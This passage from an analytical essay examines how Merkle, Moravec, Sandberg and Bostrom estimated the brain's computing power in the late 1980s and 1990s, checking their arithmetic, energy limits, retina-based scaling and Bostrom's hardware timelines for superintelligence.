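The more serious problem is that Merkle counted synapses in series, along a single route through the brain. An axon branches, and an impulse reaches the synapses on every branch. Carlsmith gives an average of 1,000 to 10,000 synapses per neuron, so when a cell on the route from the eye fires, thousands of synapses receive the signal. In this calculation Merkle counted only the one that leads to the next cell, but his synapse count includes all of them. The two calculations therefore use "synapse operation" for quantities he counted in incompatible ways.

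Merkle's other figures show that one synapse per millimetre of axon cannot be right for the brain as a whole. At that spacing, 10^15 synapses would require a billion kilometres of axon. In *Large Scale Analysis of Neural Structures*, published the same year, he wrote that the smallest axons are 0.1 micrometres thick and that the brain has a volume of 1,350 cubic centimetres. A billion kilometres of even the thinnest axon would fill nearly eight litres, almost six times the volume of the brain. The brain must therefore have far fewer synapses than he supposed, or the synapses must be much closer together.

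If synapses are closer together than Merkle assumed, an impulse drives more synapse operations per millimetre, and his limit should rise. But he calculated the energy used by myelinated stretches of axon, which carry signals over longer distances, while most synapses form on thin branches without myelin. By his own figure for membrane capacitance, an impulse uses three to four times as much energy per millimetre in a bare axon 0.1 micrometres thick as in one with myelin, and proportionally more in thicker branches. The two errors partly cancel, so his limit on synapse operations may be close to the truth, but the time it takes to recognise an image is not evidence that it is.

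A better way to estimate the limit is to start from the energy used by each synaptic signal, which requires no assumption about the spacing of synapses. *Energetics of the brain and AI*, by the computational neuroscientist Anders Sandberg, repeats a calculation he had heard from the physicist Karlheinz Meier. Cells run on a fuel molecule called ATP, and each molecule yields about 10^-19 joules. Passing one signal across a synapse uses about 100,000 of these molecules, or 10^-14 joules. Ten watts would therefore power 10^15 signals per second, half of Merkle's limit, which suggests that his answer was considerably better than his argument for it.

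### The physical minimum

Merkle's limit is easy to confuse with a much higher one that comes from physics. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that erasing information always requires some energy. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020) gives the minimum as kT ln 2 per bit, where k is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy, and T is the absolute temperature. Erasure turns a bit that could have been 0 or 1 into a definite 0, so the memory has fewer possible states. The second law of thermodynamics does not allow total disorder to fall, so the surroundings must absorb heat to make up the difference.

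At body temperature, about 310 kelvin, erasing a bit takes at least 3 × 10^-21 joules. Carlsmith divides a power supply of 20 watts by this minimum and finds that the brain can erase at most 7 × 10^21 bits per second, more than three million times Merkle's limit. Most of the difference arises because one of Merkle's jumps uses about 1.7 million times the minimum energy for erasing a bit. The rest comes from Carlsmith assuming 20 watts where Merkle assumed 10.

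| Basic event | Energy per event (joules) | Power assumed | Maximum per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasing one bit at body temperature | 3 × 10^-21 | 20 W | 7 × 10^21 |
| Using one molecule of ATP | 10^-19 | 20 W | 2 × 10^20 |
| Impulse travelling 1 mm (Merkle) | 5 × 10^-15 | 10 W | 2 × 10^15 |
| Signal crossing one synapse (Meier) | 10^-14 | 10 W | 10^15 |
| One spike, including all branches (Meier) | 10^-10 | 10 W | 10^11 |

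Landauer's minimum holds for any device at that temperature, however it is built, whereas Merkle's limit holds only for axons like the ones he described. If evolution had found a way to send signals with less energy, or if brains turned out to compute by some unknown and more efficient process, Merkle's limit would have to be raised, but Landauer's would stay the same. However, Landauer's ceiling of 7 × 10^21 is so far above most estimates that it rules out very few of them.

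Even Landauer's principle does not strictly cap the amount of computing. It applies to erasing information, and a computer can in theory avoid most erasure by keeping enough of its inputs to run every step backwards. Carlsmith gives the example of factoring a product of two primes, which takes many operations but need not destroy any information, because each such number has exactly one pair of prime factors. He nevertheless thinks it very unlikely that matching the brain takes more than 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. The experts he consulted mostly expected each useful operation in the brain to erase at least one bit, and the brain is warm, noisy and built from large parts, which makes it a poor candidate for reversible computing.

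Merkle knew this literature. In *Large Scale Analysis of Neural Structures*, he cited an article by Charles Bennett and Rolf Landauer for the "absence of theoretical limits to computation" and used it to argue that computers would keep improving. For the brain, he wanted to know what the existing machinery could do, which he could not have learned from a theoretical minimum.

Later writers have disagreed about how far the brain's energy use is above the physical minimum for computation. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, estimated the gap at about six orders of magnitude, which is also the gap for one of Merkle's jumps. Jacob Cannell objected that a synapse does something closer to multiplying and adding, which takes far more energy than flipping a switch, and that wiring uses most of the brain's energy. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* is a reply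 to Cannell.

How close the brain is to the energy limit depends on what counts as one step. Sandberg's *Energetics of the brain and AI* uses a simple model in which each spike destroys about one bit, which puts the brain roughly eleven orders of magnitude from the limit. Counting a whole spike as one step, instead of a millimetre of axon, changes the brain's apparent efficiency about as much as its apparent speed.

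### How Merkle arrived at 10^13 to 10^16

Merkle estimated 10^16 synapse operations per second from the synapse count, at most 2 × 10^15 from the energy limit, and between 10^12 and 10^14 additions per second from the retina. He concluded that the brain's raw power was between 10^13 and 10^16 operations per second.

The top of the range is the synapse count. The bottom appears to be the middle of the retina estimate, because Merkle described the energy limit of 2 × 10^15 as two orders of magnitude greater than the retina figure, which would put that figure at 2 × 10^13. He did not explain why he dropped the lower end of the retina estimate, which would have started the range at 10^12.

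He also wrote that the energy limit was "only slightly smaller" than the synapse count. The difference is a factor of five, which is small by the standards of these estimates, but the energy limit was meant to be a maximum. If the brain has enough energy for only 2 × 10^15 synapse operations per second, it cannot be performing 10^16, so at least one of the inputs must be wrong. Merkle could have corrected the synapse count by lowering the firing rate from 10 impulses per second to 2, and later measurements of the brain's energy use support a lower rate. Instead he treated the two results as confirming each other and kept the higher one.

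The range also mixes units. Merkle suggested that an analog addition was more powerful than a synapse operation, so it was not surprising that the brain performed fewer additions. If so, 10^13 and 10^16 could both be correct, with about a thousand synapse operations going into each addition. A reader who treats the range as uncertainty in a single quantity and picks a middle value of about 3 × 10^14 is averaging two different quantities. In the version he posted to sci.nanotech, Merkle put quotation marks around "operations" when he stated the range, a warning that is easy to overlook.

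For comparison, Merkle mentioned the TF-1, a parallel computer that IBM was building in Yorktown. Its designers expected it to be working in 1991 and to perform 10^12 floating-point operations per second. If one floating-point operation counts as one analog addition, that speed would have been within a factor of ten of the low end of his range for the brain. The fastest supercomputer at the end of 1997 was only 50% faster than the TF-1 was meant to be.

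### Counting parts and measuring performance

Merkle had taken a different view of this kind of counting in his article on memory, which began with estimates based on the brain's parts. The largest, 10^20 bits, came from the mathematician John von Neumann, who had added up all the nerve impulses of a lifetime. He assumed 14 bits per second for each of 10^10 nerve cells, which comes to about 3 × 10^20 bits over sixty-odd years. Other writers counted synapses and assumed that each could store a few bits, which gave totals of 10^13 bits or more.

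Merkle was not convinced by any of these. He wrote that the brain is highly redundant and that its great number of synapses does not show that they all contribute to memory. He preferred the work of Thomas K. Landauer of Bell Communications Research, who is not the Landauer of the physical limit. Thomas Landauer had avoided what Merkle called the "hardware guessing game" by measuring how much people remember.

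Landauer treated memory as a telephone line from the past to the future, and worked out its capacity by comparing what went in with what came out. In the experiments he analysed, some of them his own, people read text, looked at pictures, or listened to words, music and nonsense syllables, then took a test minutes to days later. Many tests used true-or-false or multiple-choice questions, so that even a vague memory would improve the score. Often a second group took the test without having seen the material, which showed how much people could get right by guessing. Landauer converted the difference between the groups' scores into bits and divided by the time spent studying.

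The rate was close to two bits per second, whatever the material. At that rate, a person awake sixteen hours a day for seventy years would accumulate about 3 × 10^9 bits, or some 370 megabytes. The lowest synapse-based figure is several thousand times higher, and von Neumann's is about 10^11 times higher.

Merkle acknowledged that the figure was accurate only to within a factor of ten, and that Landauer had not measured skills such as riding a bicycle or the size of short-term working memory. He still concluded that a device with human abilities might need little more hardware than already existed, if people knew how to organise it. That conclusion goes too far, because a person has to hear and understand a sentence to remember it, and Landauer's total covers what people retained but not the machinery that made sense of it.

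There is no equally direct way to measure the brain's speed. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024) estimates that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second. An advanced typist, for example, makes about ten keystrokes per second, and each carries roughly one bit because text is so predictable. This is 10^15 times less than Merkle's synapse count, but it measures the brain's output, not the computation behind it. A chess program may likewise perform billions of operations to choose a move that can be recorded in a few bits.

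The retina check is the part of the article on speed closest to Landauer's approach, because it starts from a function the tissue performs. It gives the lowest of the three results, as Landauer's method does for memory. Merkle's objection to counting synapses also applies to speed, but he kept the synapse count as the top of his range. This is defensible because he was estimating raw capacity, but anyone who uses the range to decide how powerful a computer must be has reason to be as suspicious of the top of it as Merkle was of the memory estimates.

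Counting parts is the right method for someone who wants to copy a brain. In *Large Scale Analysis of Neural Structures*, Merkle allowed 100 bits to describe each of 10^15 synapses, which gives 10^17 bits for a complete record of the brain's wiring. That is more than ten million times what Landauer's subjects would have learned in a lifetime, because the record has to include every connection, whether or not it holds a memory.

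## Moravec's revised estimate of 1998

Moravec's revised estimate for the brain was 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second, ten times the figure in *Mind Children*. He used neither of Merkle's counts. He again started from the retina, which he still rated at 1,000 MIPS, or 10^9 instructions per second, but he changed the multiplier. He finished the paper containing the new estimate in December 1997, and his *Supplemental commentary for ROBOT* lists it as an addition to the third chapter of his next book.

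### Measuring the brain in retinas

In 2004 Moravec explained that he had switched from comparing neurons to comparing volumes because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. He took the brain's volume as 1,500 cubic centimetres, about 100,000 times the retina's:

1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS

The multiplier depends on the size of the retina, which Moravec described differently in 1998 and 1999. In the 1998 paper he called it less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick. A full square centimetre of that thickness would fit into the brain only 30,000 times, so the retina behind his ratio must have been about a third of that size. In *Rise of the Robots*, a 1999 article, he gave its width as two centimetres but counted only a layer a tenth of a millimetre thick, which holds the circuits that detect edges and motion. He left out the light-sensing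 cells that make up most of the tissue. He put the weight of this layer at 0.02 grams and the brain's at 75,000 times as much, and rounded the result up to the same 100 million MIPS.

The table shows how much these choices matter. Its figures assume that the retina is a flat disc and that a gram of tissue occupies one cubic centimetre.

| What counts as the retina | Volume (cubic cm) | Brain divided by retina | Brain, instructions per second |
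|---|---|---|---|
| Size implied by the 1998 ratio | 0.015 | 100,000 | 10^14 |
| Processing layer, from its 1999 weight | 0.02 | 75,000 | 7.5 × 10^13 |
| Processing layer, from its 1999 dimensions | 0.03 | 50,000 | 5 × 10^13 |
| Full thickness, from its 1999 dimensions | 0.16 | 10,000 | 10^13 |

Scaling by volume with the whole retina included gives 10^13, the same as the 1988 estimate. Moravec had a fair reason to leave out the light-sensing cells, because a robot's camera does their job and the vision program he used for comparison only processes the resulting picture. But he made no similar exclusions for the brain. Its 1,500 grams include blood vessels, supporting cells and the long fibres that connect distant regions, while the retina's long fibres run through the optic nerve and do not count towards its size. Excluding tissue from the retina but not from the brain makes the multiplier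 larger.

In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000), Moravec called this step "a risky extrapolation that must serve until something better emerges". In the same article, he raised the number of instructions for each edge or motion detection from 100 to "a few hundred". Ten million detections per second would then take several thousand MIPS, but he put the retina at "over 1,000" MIPS and left the brain at almost 100 million.

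Moravec still expected a $1,000 computer to reach the higher target by about 2030. At one doubling every two years, the tenfold increase in the requirement should have delayed that date by six or seven years, but computing prices had fallen faster in the 1990s than he had assumed.

### Volume or neurons

The journal invited comments on the paper and published them with Moravec's replies as *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998). Robin Hanson and the physicist Wlodzislaw Duch questioned whether computing speed was what AI lacked, while Anders Sandberg and Paul Hughes questioned the estimate itself.

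Sandberg thought at first that the multiplier of 100,000 was a slip. He wrote that the brain has 10^11 to 10^12 neurons and the retina has 10^8, so the brain is only 1,000 to 10,000 times larger, and that their volumes are not comparable because the two tissues have different structures and constraints. He concluded that Moravec's figure "may be one or two orders of magnitude too small", but he presumably meant "too large". Multiplying the retina's 10^9 instructions per second by his neuron ratio gives 10^12 to 10^13 for the brain, which is a hundredth to a tenth of Moravec's 10^14.

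Moravec did not mention the slip. He replied that he had chosen volume deliberately, because evolution can produce two small neurons as easily as one neuron twice the size, and both need the same materials and energy. He argued that natural selection should therefore favour whichever arrangement computes the most in a given volume, regardless of the number of cells. He suggested that one neuron with ten thousand synapses might do the work of fifty neurons with fifty synapses each. The fifty small neurons would have only 2,500 synapses in total, so he was not proposing to count synapses either.

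This is a good reason not to count cells. A simple neuron count assumes that a large cortical neuron with thousands of inputs does no more than a tiny cell in the retina, which is hard to believe. It is a weaker reason to think that every cubic centimetre of nerve tissue computes equally fast, because all the tissue could be used as efficiently as possible and some of it could still compute faster than the rest.

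Sandberg doubted that the retina was typical. He described it as highly optimised, with a fairly stereotyped layout, and pointed out that it has to be flat to work, which lengthens the distances between its cells. The cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, is a dense three-dimensional network and might pack in much more computing power. Moravec agreed that the retina is untypical and said he would use another part of the brain if he had a convincing computer equivalent for it. He thought his estimate could be too high, because vision is so important and the retina has to be so thin that evolution may have packed more computation into it than into most tissue. It could also be too low, because the rest of the brain does not have to be transparent, so evolution may have found better designs there.

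Sandberg also worried about using MIPS as a unit, since a MIPS rating depends on the benchmark and the kind of processor. Moravec answered that the benchmarks he used usually agreed to within a factor of two. This answers the concern for comparisons between computers, but the comparison with nerve tissue is still based only on the retina.

### A thousand instructions for each neuron

Moravec conceded that the 1,000 instructions per second in his estimate for each neuron were probably too few to simulate a real one, because a real neuron can produce 1,000 finely timed pulses per second. At that rate, a program would have only one instruction to work out whether and when to send each pulse. His figures for the brain also imply an average of 1,000 synapses per neuron, so just looking up the strength of each of a neuron's synapses once a second would use all 1,000 instructions.

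Models of neurons give a clearer idea of the shortfall. A simplified model by Eugene Izhikevich, one of the examples Carlsmith collected, takes 13 floating-point operations to simulate one millisecond of a neuron's activity, or 13,000 per second. The more detailed Hodgkin-Huxley model, which follows the flow of ions through the cell membrane, takes 1.2 million per second. Both figures cover only the calculation of whether the neuron fires, not the processing of its inputs. If one such operation counts as one instruction, Moravec's budget is too small by a factor of 13 for the first model and 1,200 for the second. It would be enough for the very simple units in artificial neural networks, which would need about 100 operations per second if updated every ten milliseconds.

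Moravec's estimate depends on programs that each do the work of about a thousand neurons, and he remarked that almost all nervous systems contain groups of neurons that large. He allotted each group a million instructions per second, roughly the power of the PDP-10 on which he first tried to give a robot sight.

The retina shows that such a saving is possible in at least one case. It has about a hundred neurons for every fibre in the optic nerve, and a vision program does the work of those hundred cells with about 1,000 instructions per second because it calculates the result without modelling the cells. For most of the brain, nobody knew what result to calculate. Copying a particular brain neuron by neuron would rule out this shortcut and require far more than 100 million MIPS.

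Moravec sometimes used the figure of 1,000 instructions per second per neuron as a conversion rate. He rated a housefly, with 100,000 neurons, at 100 MIPS, the same as Navlab, Carnegie Mellon's self-driving van. This estimate scales computation by neuron count, a method he rejected for the human brain. If computation depends on volume, the same rate applies to a fly only if its neurons are as large as a person's.

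### Deep Blue and Kasparov

Moravec offered two checks on the new figure. The first came from chess. In May 1997 Deep Blue, a computer built by IBM, had beaten the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. It examined 200 million positions per second, using chips designed for nothing but chess. Moravec reckoned that chess programs on ordinary computers averaged about 16,000 instructions per position, so an ordinary computer would need the following speed to keep up:

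200 million positions per second × 16,000 instructions ≈ 3 million MIPS

Deep Blue had about a thirtieth of the computing power that Moravec estimated for the brain. Kasparov and Deep Blue were nearly equal at chess, so if the estimate is right, Kasparov played as though he could use only a thirtieth of his brain's power. Brains did not evolve to play chess, and Moravec found it plausible that the best player in history could apply his brain to the game with that efficiency, though hardly anyone else could. He concluded that the match supported his extrapolation from the retina.

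The comparison with Deep Blue supports the extrapolation very little, because Moravec had no separate measurement of Kasparov's efficiency. He got one thirtieth by dividing Deep Blue's speed by the estimate he was testing. His old estimate of 10^13 would have given an efficiency of about a third, and an estimate of 10^15 would have given about one three-hundredth. Either sounds as reasonable as one thirtieth. He rated people at less than a millionth of a MIPS at arithmetic, which implies an efficiency below one part in 10^14, so efficiency can be far lower on unnatural tasks. An excerpt from his book, *Brains, Eyes and Computers* (1998), reaches 100 million MIPS by the same extrapolation without mentioning chess.

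Deep Blue's rating is also uncertain. Hsu (1999), who designed its chess chips, confirmed the speed of 200 million positions per second in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, but estimated that a general-purpose computer would need up to 40,000 instructions to do a chip's work on each position. At that upper figure, the machine rates 8 million MIPS and Kasparov's efficiency is about one twelfth. Hsu also counted 480 chess chips where Moravec had 256, but this doesn't affect the calculation because both used the speed of the whole system.

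A factor of two or three hardly matters here compared with the choice of software, because the check uses the number of instructions Deep Blue's method required as a measure of how much computation good chess takes. Deep Blue avoided most possible lines of play through alpha-beta pruning, which drops a move as soon as the program finds one good reply to it. According to Hsu, pruning made the search up to 40 billion times faster. Without it, a machine of the same strength might have needed a billion times Moravec's figure for the whole brain.

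Better software, by contrast, lowers the estimate. The 2020 experiment *Measuring hardware overhang* ran the chess program Stockfish 8 with less and less computing power until its rating fell to Kasparov's level at 68 MIPS, about the speed of a 1994 desktop computer. The rating came from simulated matches against other programs and slower copies of Stockfish, and the test allowed the program more memory than an old machine might have had, so 68 may be somewhat too low. Still, Moravec's figure for Deep Blue's computing power is more than 40,000 times higher. If Kasparov really played with an efficiency of one thirtieth, 68 MIPS would imply a brain of about 2,000 MIPS, equivalent to two retinas.

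The match therefore gives neither an estimate of the brain's speed nor a reliable minimum. Kasparov's brain would have needed at least 3 million MIPS to compete only if Deep Blue had played as efficiently as any machine could, and Stockfish shows that Deep Blue was far less efficient than that. Deep Blue's builders also did not attribute the result to speed alone. Hsu recounted that Kasparov had found the weaknesses of an earlier version in 1996 and beaten it. For the rematch, the team treated speed as secondary and concentrated on building more chess knowledge into the chips.

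In a comment on the paper, the systems architect Dan Clemmensen took the comparison further and suggested that the hardware for human-level AI might already exist. He guessed that a $20 reprogrammable chip could do the work of one of Deep Blue's evaluators. Adding 256 of them to a high-end desktop computer would cost less than $6,000, and engineers could rewire the chips for tasks other than chess. Moravec agreed that special hardware sometimes helps, but thought the advantage tended not to last, and gave the example of modems, whose work ordinary processors were already taking over. He had also allowed in the paper that a universal computer may use ten or more times the resources of a machine specialised for one task. His estimate of 100 million MIPS is for a universal machine, so purpose-built hardware might need much less.

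### A megabyte for every MIPS

The second check compared speed with memory. Moravec observed that computers had kept roughly the same ratio between the two throughout their history. The first electronic computers could hold a few thousand bytes and do a few thousand calculations per second. Both figures had reached a million for a medium-sized computer of 1980 and a billion for a supercomputer of 1990. The ratio is one megabyte per MIPS, so a computer can run through its whole memory in about a second.

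He then estimated the brain's memory. Most of it seemed to be in the synapses, which can settle into a number of distinguishable states, and he allowed one byte for each:

10^14 synapses × 1 byte = 10^14 bytes, or 100 million megabytes

At one megabyte per MIPS, a brain with 100 million megabytes of memory should run at 100 million MIPS, the same figure Moravec had estimated from the retina.

The agreement is striking but depends on several uncertain inputs. Sandberg thought that experience with computer models supported the figure of one byte per synapse, but the number of synapses was uncertain. Merkle had used 10^15, which would have made the memory ten times larger and ended the agreement. The memory that people demonstrably use may also be far smaller than the number of synapses suggests. Thomas Landauer estimated from experiments that a person learns about 370 megabytes in a lifetime,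 an approach Merkle had preferred to counting synapses. At the same ratio of memory to speed, 370 megabytes would require 370 MIPS, well below the 1,000 MIPS that Moravec allowed for the retina alone.

There is also no obvious reason why brains should share the ratio. Moravec thought computers had it because buyers want memory and speed in balance. A computer with too little memory for its speed can run only small programs, and one with too much runs large programs unpleasantly slowly. His example was the Apple Macintosh, which came with the same half-MIPS speed and anything from an eighth of a megabyte to four megabytes of memory. He considered the version with the least memory too cramped and the one with the most intolerably slow. The ratio varied 32-fold within this one line of computers, so a match to within a factor of ten would not have been surprising.

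Moravec recognised that people had probably influenced the ratio in machines, since engineers design computers to respond at a human pace, and he thought this was why the ratio suited robots that deal with people. He also listed exceptions, such as video processors, which have many MIPS for each megabyte, and time-lapse security cameras, which have many megabytes for each MIPS. Because the ratio varies with the task, it is only a rough guide to a brain, which performs thousands of tasks at different speeds. His 1988 estimate would have failed the check by a factor of ten, but a discrepancy of that size would not have been good evidence against it.

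### Counting columns

Sandberg offered an estimate of his own, based on the cortex. Its roughly 30 billion neurons appear to form columns of about 100 cells each, and he treated each column as a unit that represents one state or idea. The calculation in his comment goes as follows:

- The cortex has around 10^8 columns.
- Each column connects to about 1% of the others, which makes 10^14 links.
- Each link carries about 100 spikes per second, which makes 10^16 signals per second.
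- At one instruction per signal, which he thought reasonable for dedicated hardware, the brain needs 10^16 instructions per second, or 10 billion MIPS.

Sandberg's estimate is a hundred times Moravec's figure. Thirty billion neurons in groups of 100 make 3 × 10^8 columns, which Sandberg rounded down to 10^8. The number of links grows with the square of the number of columns, so the rounding lowers the estimate by a factor of nine. Without rounding, it would be close to 10^17.

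Counting by columns gives the same result here as a plain synapse count, because the hundred trillion links equal Moravec's count of the brain's synapses and he multiplies them by 100 spikes per second. Merkle had also reached 10^16 by counting synapses, but he used ten times as many synapses and a tenth of the firing rate, and these differences cancel.

Moravec rejected this way of measuring, replying that the brain's physical layout can make a huge difference to how much useful computation a given amount of switching produces, and that only the final computation matters, "not the fuss in doing it". His objection was fair for someone who wants only the brain's results, since slow tissue may need a thousand spikes to do what a computer does in one step. But anyone simulating the columns would have to compute every signal between them.

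Sandberg had opened his review by calling estimates of the brain's capacity "fairly robust", but his own estimates differed by up to a factor of 10,000. His neuron count implied as little as 10^12 instructions per second, while his calculation based on columns gave 10^16. Moravec's 10^14 is halfway between them in orders of magnitude, but the size of the gap is a better guide to the state of the evidence than its midpoint.

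### Microtubules

Hughes thought the estimate left out microtubules, tiny protein tubes that form part of every neuron's internal skeleton. He believed that networks of them influence the chemical signals between cells, and he asked why Moravec and others still treated the neuron as a simple on/off switch. If microtubules turned out to play a vital part in the brain's computing, Hughes wrote, Moravec would have to raise his estimates by at least two orders of magnitude, which would mean 10^16 instructions per second or more.

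Moravec answered that his comparison starts with the whole retina, not with neurons, so it already includes whatever goes on inside the retina's cells. The estimate would miss a relevant mechanism only if the retina produced something that nobody yet suspected.

This reply is convincing against microtubules in particular. Duch saw no evidence that microtubules compute anything, and he pointed out that they occur in the cells of all plants and animals, so the retina has them too. If they do help neurons compute, a program that matches the retina's performance has already matched their contribution to it. The reply would be much weaker against a mechanism that the cortex uses and the retina does not, such as whatever allows a person to learn a language.

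## Bostrom's range of 1998

Bostrom used Moravec's 10^14 as the bottom of a range and worked out the top himself. In October 1997 he told a mailing list, in *Genius dogs* (Bostrom, 1997), that he was writing a paper on why superintelligence might well arrive within 30 or 40 years, even without nanotechnology. By superintelligence he meant an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including science and social skills. He published the paper in 1998 and added postscripts until 2008. A draft from December 1997 (Bostrom, 1997) already contains the range of 10^14 to 10^17 operations per second, with the same inputs and dates as the published version.

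### The upper figure

For the top of the range, Bostrom multiplied the number of neurons by the synapses on each, the signals that each synapse carries per second and the information in each signal:

10^11 neurons × 5,000 synapses × 100 signals per second × 5 bits = 2.5 × 10^17 bits per second

Bostrom wrote the result as "10^17 ops", rounding it down by a factor of 2.5 and changing the unit from bits to operations. The rounded figure is still ten times Merkle's synapse-based estimate of 10^16. Bostrom assumed half as many synapses as Merkle, but ten times the firing rate and five bits per signal, so his unrounded figure is 25 times Merkle's.

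Bostrom introduced the five bits with the word "say" and gave no reason for them. Five bits can distinguish 32 messages. A spike is all-or-nothing, so the extra information would have to lie in its timing or in the strength of the synapse.

Bits and operations also measure different things. The number of bits in a signal is how much information it can carry to the receiving cell. An operation is something the cell, or a computer imitating it, does with the signal. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* treats spikes crossing synapses as messages and uses their number as a minimum for the communication a computer needs to simulate the brain's connections and firing. The computer also has to do arithmetic on each message. In a very simple model, it multiplies the signal by the strength of the synapse and adds the result to a running total, which takes two operations however many bits the signal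 carries. Bostrom's inputs imply 5 × 10^16 signals per second, so this model would need 10^17 operations per second, the same as his rounded figure.

That is a coincidence, and a more detailed model gives a different result. Carlsmith's study for Open Philanthropy quotes a 2010 estimate by engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar of at least 50 floating-point operations for each spike at a synapse. At Bostrom's rate of signals, that comes to 2.5 × 10^18 operations per second.

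Bostrom's figure of 5 × 10^16 signals per second is too high for the brain's energy supply, at 25 times Merkle's energy limit of 2 × 10^15 synapse operations per second. At 10^-14 joules per signal, the value in Meier's calculation, that many signals would use 500 watts, about twenty times what the brain consumes. Bostrom did not mention Merkle's limit, but he wrote in a note that his inputs seemed too high rather than too low. He presented the result as an upper bound and said that the true value "might be much lower".

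### The lower figure

Bostrom took the lower figure from Moravec without rederiving it, and he described Moravec's method incorrectly. He wrote that Moravec found the average computing capacity per neuron in a well-understood region and multiplied it by the number of neurons in the brain, but Moravec scaled by volume. Scaling by neurons gives 10^12 for the brain, a hundredth of the figure Bostrom quoted.

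The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 ran at 1.5 × 10^12 operations per second, so by the method as Bostrom described it, a computer had already passed the bottom of the range when he wrote the paper.

Bostrom later described Moravec's method correctly. In a June 1999 mailing-list post, *Re: Volume of Human-Equivalent Intelligence*, he wrote that Moravec had multiplied by the ratio of the brain's size to the retina's. In *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?*, Bostrom (2001) credited the 10^14 figure to *Mind Children*, where Moravec's figure was 10^13.

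### Is the gap redundancy?

The ends of the range are a factor of 1,000 apart, or 2,500 without the rounding. Bostrom attributed the gap to redundancy, which a count of every signal includes and an efficient program could leave out. He expected the cortex to be more redundant than the retina, because finding edges is a low-level task that evolution and learning have probably optimised more than higher thought. If the cortex is at least as redundant as the retina, 10^14 would be enough for the whole brain.

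The size of the gap depends on choices unrelated to redundancy. The table starts from Bostrom's inputs and replaces them one at a time with figures that Merkle or Moravec used. The changes in the second, third and fourth rows are cumulative.

| Inputs | Upper figure | Lower figure | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's own, unrounded | 2.5 × 10^17 | 10^14 | 2,500 |
| Counting signals instead of bits | 5 × 10^16 | 10^14 | 500 |
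| Also 10 signals per second (Merkle) | 5 × 10^15 | 10^14 | 50 |
| Also 10^14 synapses (Moravec) | 10^15 | 10^14 | 10 |
| Bostrom's own, with the retina scaled by neurons | 2.5 × 10^17 | 10^12 | 250,000 |

A gap that can be anything from 10 to 250,000 is poor evidence of how much repetition there is in the brain.

The other difficulty is that the retina seems to have little redundancy. The lower figure comes entirely from comparing the retina with a vision program, so if the program saves computing by removing redundancy, the retina should have a lot of it. But Carlsmith quotes a 2001 paper in which Keat and colleagues wrote that neurons in the early visual system divide up the visual field with little redundancy, which leaves few equivalent cells whose signals the brain could average. This supports Bostrom's belief that the retina is less redundant than the cortex, but it undermines his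 explanation of the gap. The vision program probably saves most of its computing by not modelling the cells at all.

The two ways of reducing compute require different knowledge. An engineer with reliable hardware can replace a thousand neurons that carry the same message with one, knowing only that they are duplicates. But if each neuron contributes something different, the engineer has to know what the group computes before writing a program that needs less compute.

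Bostrom's lower figure requires the efficient programs that Moravec had assumed, which use a million operations per second for each group of a thousand neurons. Simulating the same neurons one by one, with Bostrom's inputs, takes 2.5 billion operations per second. Bostrom thought it plausible that once people could simulate simplified neurons and connect them as the brain does, they would also be able to replace whole groups of neurons with programs that need less computation.

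Bostrom wrote that this optimisation will be possible only after human-equivalent AI exists, unless engineers can build the more efficient modules without first building a whole brain. If they can't, the first such machine would need close to the upper figure, and only its successors would benefit from the lower one. The early dates in the paper therefore depend on people understanding the cortex well enough to write those modules before they have a working copy of the brain to study.

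Bostrom also considered whether memory would limit a simulation. Like Moravec, he assumed that a computer would have one byte of memory for each operation per second, and that a simulation would need one byte for each synapse. Since each synapse handled 100 signals per second, a simulation of individual neurons would run short of speed long before it ran short of memory. At his lower figure of 10^14 operations per second, memory would run short first, because his 5 × 10^14 synapses would need 5 × 10^14 bytes. He assumed that anyone who could reduce the required speed a thousandfold could also reduce the required memory at least tenfold. Moravec's retina comparison doesn't support this assumption, because it measures only processing, not storage. In his 1999 post, Bostrom was more careful about redundancy in the brain's memory and wrote, "We simply don't know."

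### From the range to dates

Bostrom estimated when the hardware would be available by starting from the speed of the best supercomputer at the time, 1.5 × 10^12 operations per second, and assuming that speed doubles every 12 or 18 months. The table repeats the calculation.

| Target (operations per second) | Doublings needed | Date at 12 months | Date at 18 months | Bostrom's dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
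| 10^14 | 6.1 | 2004 | 2007 | 2004 and 2008 |
| 10^17 | 16.0 | 2014 | 2022 | – |
| 2.5 × 10^17 | 17.3 | 2015 | 2024 | 2015 and 2024 |

Bostrom gave the upper figure as 10^17, but his dates for it fit the unrounded 2.5 × 10^17, which shows that he rounded the figure only when he wrote it down. His date of 2008 for the lower figure is about a year later than the arithmetic gives, but neither discrepancy matters much.

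These dates are for the best supercomputers. Bostrom thought general AI researchers might have to wait up to ten years longer for machines of the same speed, depending on their funding. He did not expect more money to bring the hardware itself much sooner. The US government had ordered a machine twice as fast as the record holder for $94 million, and at that rate 10^14 operations per second would have cost about $3 billion.

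Bostrom left out the cheaper option of spreading the work across volunteers' computers. A project of the time aimed to get 10^13 operations per second from 100,000 volunteers, whose computers would work on small pieces of a problem whenever the screen saver was running. A million volunteers would have reached the lower figure. Bostrom thought brain simulations should be fairly easy to divide up this way, but treated the idea only as an extra reason to expect computing power to keep growing.

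Both dates for the upper figure fall after 2012, beyond the fifteen years for which Bostrom trusted Moore's law. He based them on technologies then in development. He expected existing silicon technology to reach its physical limit in about 2007, and listed possible ways past it, including shorter wavelengths of light for etching chips, chips with more layers, new materials such as gallium arsenide, and large numbers of moderately fast processors working in parallel. These are fair reasons to expect continued progress, but they don't support any particular doubling time.

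The earlier dates require knowledge of the cortex by 2004 to 2008. Bostrom wrote that this might be available, but in his discussion of the neuroscience he guessed that even the basic principles would take until about 2012.

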